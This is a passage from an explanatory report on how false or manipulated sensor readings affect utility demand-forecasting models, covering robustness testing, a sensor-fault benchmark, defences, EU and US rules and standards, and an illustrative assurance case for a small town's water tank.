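The power company whose demand rises by 30 megawatts per degree could reject any model whose forecast changes by more than, say, 35 megawatts per degree. A half-degree error in the temperature could then shift the forecast by at most 17.5 megawatts. Limiting this slope is better than capping the total effect of heat, because a cap would make the forecast too low on the hottest days.

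The limit has to apply to all the temperature inputs together. Suppose a model adds 60 megawatts for each degree today and subtracts 30 for each degree yesterday. If both days are one degree warmer, the forecast rises by a plausible 30 megawatts. But if someone raises today's reading by one degree and lowers yesterday's by one degree, it rises by 90. The company should therefore limit the sum of the absolute responses, which here is 90 megawatts per degree.

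#### Separate data sources

Taking the median of several demand forecasts helps only if they don't share the false data. A utility could combine a model that uses one weather provider, a model that uses another, and a model that uses only past demand. All three still use past demand, so a false inflow reading can affect them all. At least one should take its demand data from another instrument, for example by estimating flow from the pumps' electricity use.

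### Why hiding gradients is weak protection

A utility might try to stop gradient attacks by keeping the model secret, rounding its forecasts or adding a little random noise to each one. None of these measures makes the forecast less sensitive to false readings. An attacker can still use a substitute model or inflate all the readings.

An attacker can also average out noise added to the output. If the utility adds random errors of 5 megawatts to its forecasts, the average forecast from 100 repeated queries is off by only about 0.5 megawatts. Randomized smoothing uses noise too, but its guarantee comes from the averaging and holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method.

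Hidden gradients can also mislead the utility's own testers. If a model rounds its forecasts to the nearest 10 megawatts, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives a gradient attack no direction for changing the readings. The model then looks perfectly robust, even though a small change in the readings could still shift the forecast by 10 megawatts. Testers should also try attacks that don't use gradients. If these do more damage than the gradient attack, the gradient test overstated the model's robustness.

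### SensorFault-Bench

Most false readings come from faults rather than attackers, and a model should withstand both. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, May 2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, a public test of how well models withstand faults. It covers air quality in Beijing, the output of a wind turbine, electricity transformers and freeway traffic, but not water or electricity demand. The test adds one kind of fault at a time to the last 96 hours of readings and leaves the true future values unchanged.

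| Fault | Strongest version |
|---|---|
| Drift | All readings 0.75 standard deviations too high |
| Attenuation | Ups and downs shrunk to a quarter |
| Noise | Random errors of one standard deviation |
| Spike | One reading 7.5 standard deviations too high |
| Time stretch | Half the window runs at a fifth of normal speed |
| Time compression | Half the window runs ten times too fast, then repeats its last value |
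| Stuck sensor | One value repeated for the whole window |
| Missing data | Half the window missing from all sensors, filled with the last value |

The strength varies at random from zero to these levels. Except for missing data, each fault affects at most half the sensors. The main score is a model's mean squared error under its worst fault divided by its error on clean data, so a score of 1.5 means the fault raises the error by half.

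#### Clean accuracy and robustness

The researchers compared seven forecasting methods. The table shows which method had the lowest mean squared error on clean data, and which had the lowest when each was tested under the fault that raised its error most.

| Dataset | Best on clean data | Its error with faults | Best with faults | Its error with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU | 0.352 | GRU | 0.352 |
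| Wind turbine | ModernTCN | 0.397 | GRU | 0.368 |
| Transformers | PatchTST | 0.566 | DLinear | 0.548 |
| Freeway traffic | PatchTST | 0.759 | ModernTCN | 0.728 |

The model that was most accurate on clean data was also the most accurate on faulty data in only one of four cases. In the other three, its error on faulty data was just 3% to 8% higher than the best model's.

A much larger difference appeared when the researchers retrained PatchTST, a transformer, on the Beijing data from other random starting points. Its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but its error under the worst fault was 0.465, 1.154 and 0.445 in the three runs. A utility that retrains its model every month could end up with one as vulnerable as the second run's without noticing, so it should repeat the fault test after each retraining.

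Chronos-2, the pretrained model, had the worst scores on the transformer and traffic data (1.45 and 1.91), both because of stuck sensors. On clean wind turbine data, it was less accurate than repeating the last value.

#### Which methods helped

The researchers also applied seven robustness methods to the five models they trained themselves. The table shows how five of these methods changed the main score on average. Negative numbers are improvements.

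| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformers | Freeway traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Training with random noise | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Training with similar faults | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Averaging several models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Rescaling each window (RevIN) | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

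Adversarial training helped where wrong values did the most damage, as on the first two datasets, but not where the main problem was stuck or missing data. It did little harm to accuracy in these tests, and clean error fell slightly on three of the four datasets. Training with random noise is simpler and did about as well on the Beijing data, though it raised the clean error there by about 8%. Randomized smoothing, which doesn't change the trained model, made almost no difference on the first three datasets.

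Rescaling each input window by its own mean and spread made models more sensitive to faults on all four datasets, probably because a stuck or drifting sensor distorts the mean and spread, which then distort every reading in the window. Kaljevic and colleagues rescale their electricity data in a similar way. The practice is common, so a utility should check whether its software does it.

### What a fault test can say about an attack

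Windmann and colleagues left out deliberate attacks because an attack depends on the model it targets, while the faults in their test are the same for every model. A bad score suggests a model may also be vulnerable to attacks, since anyone who controls a meter can freeze its readings. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model can withstand them. The German wind model passed a noise test almost perfectly, even though the researchers used the worst of 100 random patterns for each forecast, but it failed when they used the model's gradient to choose the changes.

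The benchmark also averages over random times and strengths, while an attacker can wait for the hottest day of the year. Its changes to the readings are mostly far larger than those in an attack with a small ε, so the two tests cover different risks. The researchers warn that their scores cannot certify safety and that a utility needs to check its model against faults recorded in its own system.

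### A test for a utility's own model

A utility can combine both kinds of test on an offline copy of its model, so that no false value reaches the live system:

1. **Set limits in physical units.** For each instrument, decide how wrong a reading could be without anyone noticing, for example half a degree or 5 cubic meters. Keep each false reading the same in every window that contains it.
2. **Choose the days.** Use data from after the training period and include the hottest and coldest days, holidays and days with little spare capacity.
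3. **Alter the readings.** Compare true readings with random errors, constant offsets in both directions, faults from the utility's own records, and the worst changes that attacks with and without gradients can find. Base these attacks on the current model, not an earlier version.
4. **Run the detectors.** Record which of the altered readings set off an alarm, and how soon.
5. **Follow the forecast to the decision.** Feed each forecast into the program that schedules pumps or power stations, and record the results in cubic meters, megawatts and dollars.
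6. **Decide in advance what counts as a failure,** and repeat the test after every retraining.

The following made-up figures compare the invented town's current model with an adversarially trained one. They show the largest amount, in cubic meters, by which each model underestimates a day's demand.

| Readings | Current model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90 | 98 |
| Random errors up to 5 m³ and 0.5 °C | 93 | 99 |
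| Worst changes up to 5 m³ and 0.5 °C | 165 | 120 |
| Inflow meter frozen for three days | 190 | 185 |

The tank starts the day with 150 cubic meters above its reserve, so the town counts any underestimate larger than that as a failure. The current model passes when the errors are random but fails under attack. The new model passes both tests, though its errors on true readings are slightly larger. Neither model handles the frozen meter, and more training of the same kind is unlikely to change that. The town needs either a detector that flags unchanging readings or a second inflow meter.

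## Standards, laws and assurance practice

No law or standard in force in December 2026 appears to explicitly require a utility to test how false readings would change its pumping or generation. Cybersecurity laws require many utilities to protect their devices and networks but do not address the forecasting model. The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulated inputs, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and they probably won't cover most demand forecasting systems.

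### Is a demand forecaster "high-risk" in the EU?

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people's health and safety.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all hold:

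- The system is a safety component.
- It helps to manage or operate one of the listed services.
- The government has designated the organization that uses it as a "critical entity."

The third condition comes from the European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities, which gave member states until July 17, 2026, to designate those entities. The same forecaster could therefore be high-risk in a large city and exempt in a small town.

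Most of the dispute is likely to be about the first condition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, amended the AI Act to clarify the term "safety component." A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only to improve performance or efficiency do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

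The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Detection of unusual grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Yes |
| Forecast of energy demand to optimize the grid | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |
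| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No |

The imbalance example is hard to reconcile with the amended law. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but excludes the system on the grounds that it has no direct link to harm. In the Swiss simulations, false load forecasts led to load shedding, but operators had little chance to respond. The Commission also excludes demand forecasts on the assumption that separate systems handle safety.

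None of the examples covers water demand. If an operator reviews the pump schedule and a separate float switch protects the tank, the forecaster is probably not a safety component. The case for calling it one is stronger if its output controls the pumps automatically and nothing else would stop the tank from running dry.

A utility's detector for false readings could be high-risk even if its forecaster is not. The Commission treats anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports critical grid decisions, but not if it only gives operators additional information or serves cybersecurity. The same software's classification could therefore depend on how the utility uses its alarms.

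These answers are provisional. The European Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19, before the EU adopted the amended definition, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) also note that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

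### What Article 15 requires

If a forecaster is high-risk, its provider has to meet the requirements in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The provider is usually the company that develops the forecaster or sells it under its own name, but a utility that builds one for its own use is also a provider.

The provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and a backup or fail-safe plan can help achieve this. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

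Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Suppose a false reading leads a town to pump too little water, and pressure drops. Customers then draw less water, the meters correctly record lower consumption, and the model is then retrained on those readings as if demand had fallen. The low readings stay in the archive even if the original false one is gone by then.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs. Article 15 of the Act addresses errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. A stuck meter and a deliberately frozen one look alike in the data, so a utility can test both cases together.

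The article sets no numerical limits. A provider would normally look for them in harmonized standards, because a system that meets those standards is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. A provider therefore has no official figure for how far a false reading may shift a forecast.

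### Dates and suppliers

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in utilities from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Under the amendment, a system already in use by the later date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Routine monthly retraining probably doesn't count as a significant change, but replacing a regression with a pretrained neural network might.

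High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. This could affect city-owned utilities, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

The amended law also helps providers who build on someone else's model. If a high-risk forecaster used TimeGPT, the forecaster's provider and Nixtla would have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty does not cover most free and open-source components, so a provider that used TimesFM might have to do more of the testing itself.

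Article 15 does not apply to a forecaster that is not high-risk. The utility still has to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but the law does not require any particular level.

### Network security under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organizations in sectors that include energy and drinking water. These organizations must analyze risks, control access, plan for emergencies and check the security of their suppliers. A utility can apply these duties to its meter database, weather provider and hosted forecasting service, whether or not its forecasting model is classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

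Utilities must give a warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. If someone changes a reading by 5 cubic meters and the operator then corrects the pump schedule, the utility may not have to report it. Regulators could therefore miss the small cases that would show whether anyone is trying to manipulate forecasts.

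Member states had to put NIS2 into national law by October 2024. DEKRA's *NIS2 Cybersecurity Reform Proposed* (2026) reports that 22 of the 27 had done so by April 2026. The Commission proposed amendments in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* describes them as leaving the core security duties largely unchanged.

The proposal would let organizations use cybersecurity certificates to make compliance easier, according to a European Parliament summary. A&O Shearman's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* notes that a certificate would not release them from their other duties. A certificate for a utility's security management would also be little evidence of how its forecaster responds to a wrong temperature input.

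### Water utilities in the United States

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience every five years. The assessment covers deliberate attacks and natural hazards, and includes computer systems and monitoring practices. The utility must prepare or update an emergency response plan within six months of the assessment.

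Systems serving up to 49,999 people had to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by June 30, 2026, about a month before the summer attacks, that they had completed their latest assessments. They do not have to submit the assessments. Their updated emergency plans are due by the end of December.

A utility could include false readings in its assessment, because a forecaster is a computer system and depends on monitoring. But the law does not mention demand forecasts or set a test for them, so a utility could assess the risk that an intruder stops its pumps and never consider what would happen if the pumps followed a false forecast.

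The invented town would not have to do even that. It uses about 620 cubic meters of water a day, so if it had more than 3,300 residents, it would be using less than 190 liters per person, which would be low for an American town.

Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) estimate in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* that about 45,000 US water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. About 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems serve most of the population. The five-year assessments apply only to these larger systems, which make up about a tenth of the total.

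The EPA has limited power to go further. In 2023 it issued a memo that interpreted existing rules as covering cybersecurity, but withdrew it after opposition and legal challenges from the water sector. According to Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, the agency can still act on critical security flaws in an emergency but has no clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules.

### Electricity companies in North America

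Electricity companies face stricter rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid and the large power stations connected to it. Its critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover topics including access control, network boundaries, software changes and incident response.

Whether NERC's cybersecurity standards cover a forecasting program depends mainly on how fast the program could affect the grid. NERC's definition of a critical cyber asset includes equipment whose failure or misuse would harm grid operations within 15 minutes. A program that forecasts tomorrow's load would usually fall outside this definition because its output affects the grid hours later, but one that automatically adjusts generation every five minutes might fall within it.

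The 15-minute limit makes sense for a substation controller, because nobody has time to correct an error. It works less well for a forecast, because a decision based on the forecast can become irreversible before any harm occurs. If a false forecast leads the operator to leave a slow-starting power station off overnight, the operator can't start it in time for the morning peak, even after discovering the error.

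A forecasting system that runs on a protected control-center network usually has to meet some of the same security requirements as the other equipment there. It could have less protection on an office network or at an outside company. NERC also requires companies to protect real-time monitoring data sent between control centers.

Another NERC standard, MOD-031, deals with demand forecasts directly. Companies may have to explain how last year's peak forecast compared with actual demand and how they changed their methods afterwards. This comparison could expose a persistent error, but it relies on the recorded demand being correct and includes no check for whether someone manipulated the records.

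More rules would not necessarily improve testing. Shi and colleagues cite a study of NERC audits, which found that the audits required extensive evidence, applied a uniform process to different companies, and relied on auditors who lacked knowledge of operational technology. Auditors who struggle to assess a substation controller will probably also struggle to assess an attack on an LSTM.

### Guidance on AI

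In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise utilities to understand the risks of AI, use it in operational technology only with good reason, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe measures.

Its advice on fail-safe measures is particularly useful for demand forecasting. The utility has to decide in advance what the pumps will do when nobody trusts the forecast. This protects the supply whether an attacker, a broken meter or a software error made the forecast wrong.

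NIST's catalog of attacks on machine learning is also voluntary. It gives utilities and vendors a shared vocabulary, so a contract can require the vendor to test its model against white-box evasion attacks. But the utility still has to choose the perturbation limits and define what counts as a failure, because a testing requirement means little without them.

### Technical standards

#### IEC 62443: industrial control systems

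IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Its central method is to group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones. Each zone has a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

A utility can use zones to keep its measurements independent. If it puts its flow meter and tank gauge in separate zones, an intruder who reaches one cannot automatically change the other. A mass balance can then reveal a false reading.

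The standard also requires control systems to check the syntax and content of their inputs. This check can reject a temperature of 900 °C or a letter where a number should be, but a reading that someone has changed from 620 cubic meters to 615 still looks valid. A certificate that a controller meets the standard is therefore good evidence about the controller but weak evidence about the forecast that uses its readings.

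#### ISO/IEC 24029: neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, not just for selected examples.

For a demand forecaster, a useful property would be

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\kappa \quad\text{for every change with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon_i$$

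where $\varepsilon_i$ is the limit for reading $i$ and $\kappa$ is the largest acceptable shift in the forecast. A utility can work out $\kappa$ from its tank. The town has 150 cubic meters above its reserve at midnight, and its adversarially trained model underestimated demand by at most 98 cubic meters with true readings. That leaves

$$\kappa = 150 - 98 = 52 \text{ m}^3$$

If software can prove that no allowed change shifts the forecast by more than 52 cubic meters, the tank keeps its reserve on any day when the ordinary error is no worse than in the test. The proof would not cover a hotter day with a larger ordinary error, or a meter that is wrong by more than the limit.

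For an LSTM, the software may fail to prove a limit of 52 even if the true maximum is 30, so a failed proof is not evidence that the model is dangerous. A successful proof is evidence that the model is safe only when combined with the tank calculation.

#### Rules for weather stations

The World Meteorological Organization and ISO (in ISO 19289) classify weather stations by their surroundings, from class 1 (best) to class 5. For temperature, a class 1 station must be more than 100 meters from buildings, parking lots and other sources of heat. Poor siting can add an error of up to 2 °C in class 4 and up to 5 °C in class 5.

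For the power company whose demand rises by 30 megawatts per degree on hot days, a temperature error of 2 °C shifts the forecast by 60 megawatts. A model trained on data from the same station can learn to correct for a constant error, but not for one that depends on the wind or one caused by someone heating the thermometer on a single afternoon.

The class helps judge natural errors but does not measure security. A class 1 station in an open field may be easier for a stranger to reach than a class 4 station behind an airport fence. The World Meteorological Organization's quality checks, such as Zahumenský's limits on sudden changes, can catch some tampering, but a utility should also check who has physical access to the instrument.

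### The case for binding rules

Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky argue for stronger defenses at large water utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. They cite an estimate that about 80% of US water systems lack basic cybersecurity. Advice on passwords and internet connections existed long before the 2026 attacks, so more voluntary guidance alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

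There is also an economic argument for a binding rule, which would make the utility pay for some prevention. Customers usually can't switch to another water company, so a utility that neglects security does not lose them to a safer competitor. If the water supply fails, residents, hospitals and the fire department bear much of the losses.

Jones reports that after the attacks there were calls for minimum standards, more funding and better intelligence sharing. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. The federal government and Texas started a pilot program in which private companies look for weaknesses at no cost to utilities.

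Small utilities have a serious objection about cost and staff. If a cybersecurity specialist costs $120,000 a year, that is 24 cents per resident in a city of 500,000 people and $60 in a town of 2,000. The town also may not find anyone to take the job. Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* reports that utilities were asking for help after the July attacks.

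Divided equally among roughly 50,000 systems, even $600 million would give each about $12,000 per year, only a tenth of the specialist's cost. If the money went only to the 4,950 large and medium-sized systems, each would get about $121,000, but the small ones would get nothing.

A uniform rule could reduce security if a town's only technician spent the week preparing audit evidence instead of replacing default passwords. European regulators recognize this problem. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines for critical entities recommend cost-effective measures suited to the organization's size, and the proposed NIS2 amendments would reduce the burden on some smaller companies.

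The cost objection is weaker for forecasting software that many utilities buy from the same vendor. If a vendor spends $50,000 on robustness tests and sells the forecaster to 500 utilities, the tests cost $100 per utility. Each utility would then only have to check whether its own tank and pumps could handle the worst-case forecast error the vendor found. A rule that required vendors to publish these results would help small utilities more than a rule that made each utility hire an expert.

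Large utilities could reasonably be required to run the full test themselves, from readings to operating decisions, because they have the staff and the data and their errors affect more people. A small utility should first have working passwords, a controller that is not on the public internet and a tested float switch.

### What the rules leave out

The table compares the main rules and standards as of early December 2026.

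| Rule or standard | Legal force | What it mainly covers | How it could apply to a false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | The AI system | Resilience to faults and manipulated inputs |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Networks, data and suppliers | Access control, incident reports |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act | Binding above 3,300 people served | Risks to the whole water system | Utility may include it in the assessment |
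| NERC CIP standards | Binding | Systems that can quickly affect the grid | Protection of the equipment and some real-time data |
| CISA guidance on AI | Voluntary | AI in operational technology | Oversight and fail-safe measures |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Control systems and their components | Secure zones, input checks |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Neural networks | Limits on the change in output |

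A utility could carry out most of a full test by combining several of these. IEC 62443 helps it decide which instruments one intruder could reach, ISO/IEC 24029 helps it measure the effect on the forecast, and it could record the result in its risk assessment. None of them requires the utility to connect these steps and calculate the effect in cubic meters or megawatts.

This gap exists partly because utilities divide the work among separate teams. The security team protects the meter, the data team maintains the model and the operators run the pumps. Each can meet its own standard while assuming that someone else has checked the effect of a false reading.

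### An assurance case for a town's forecaster

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use. Each claim comes with its evidence, any remaining doubts and the events that should trigger a review. Assurance cases are common in industries such as rail and nuclear power, and they also work for a small water utility.

The main claim for the invented town is that false readings will not make the tank drop below the 150 cubic meters it keeps for fires and breakdowns. The tank normally holds 300 cubic meters at midnight. If $V_0$ is the volume at midnight, $U$ the largest underestimate of the day's demand and $R$ the reserve, the schedule is safe without any correction if

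$$V_0 - U \ge R$$

The town uses the adversarially trained model. The following case is made up but uses the test results and the tank from earlier examples.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small false readings leave the reserve intact | Largest underestimate in attack tests: 120 m³ | A better attack or a hotter day could do more | Retraining, or less than 270 m³ in the tank at midnight |
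| A frozen inflow meter leaves it intact | An alarm sounds after three hours without any change, and the operator then plans for 800 m³ | Replayed old readings would not set off this alarm | A failed alarm test, or demand above 800 m³ |
| Slow bias in the records stays small | The yearly water audit shows steady losses of 10% | Bias can grow between audits | Losses change by two percentage points |
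| The pump starts even if the forecast and the digital readings are wrong | A float switch starts it at 170 m³, and staff test it every month | The pump could be out of service | A failed test, or any planned pump maintenance |

#### Small false readings

The tests covered changes of up to 5 cubic meters and 0.5 °C. In the worst case, the tank ends the day with 300 − 120 = 180 cubic meters, 30 more than the reserve. But if it starts with less than 270, the same error takes it below the reserve of 150. The claim therefore depends as much on the midnight level as on the model, and the operator should check that level on the gauge at the tank.

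#### A frozen meter

When the inflow meter froze for three days, the model underestimated demand by up to 185 cubic meters. The tank would end the day with 115 cubic meters, so the model alone does not support this claim, and the town needs the alarm.

The usual fallback, the four-week average, does not solve the problem because it was 160 cubic meters too low on the first day of the heatwave. An error that size would leave 140 cubic meters in the tank. The town therefore plans for 800 cubic meters after a summer alarm, which costs $5 to $6 more.

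#### Slow bias

The attack tests cannot reveal a bias already in the archive, but the water audit gives some evidence of one. If the calculated loss falls from 10% to 8% while customers still pay for 540 cubic meters a day, recorded inflow has fallen from 600 to 587 cubic meters a day, an error of about 2.2%.

On a day when the town uses 800 cubic meters, a 2.2% error adds about 17 cubic meters to the underestimate. Combined with the worst small attack, this brings the underestimate to about 137 cubic meters, still less than 150. Adding the two is only a rough check, so the town should repeat the attack test with a biased archive.

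#### The float switch

On the hot day, the town uses about 47 cubic meters an hour during the busiest six hours, and the pump can deliver 60. Once the float switch starts the pump, the water level in the tank should stop falling and slowly rise. Demand could briefly exceed 60, so the switch starts the pump at 170 cubic meters instead of 150.

The best evidence in the assurance case concerns the switch and the large pump, not the forecaster. They protect the supply even against attacks that nobody thought to test, provided that the switch is independent of the network and the pump works. The smaller pump delivers only 30 cubic meters an hour, which is too little to support this claim.

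#### The decision

The town's manager could approve the forecaster for daily pump schedules on condition that the frozen-meter alarm is active and staff do not take the large pump out of service during a heatwave. If the pump breaks down anyway, the operator should fill the tank early and prepare to ask residents to save water. Someone who did not build the model should check the calculations, and the manager should sign and date the document.

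A larger utility would need more evidence, such as tests for each pressure zone. If its forecaster became high-risk under the AI Act, the utility could reuse much of the file. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guide lists robustness test reports and documented accuracy, error rates and limits among the evidence of compliance.
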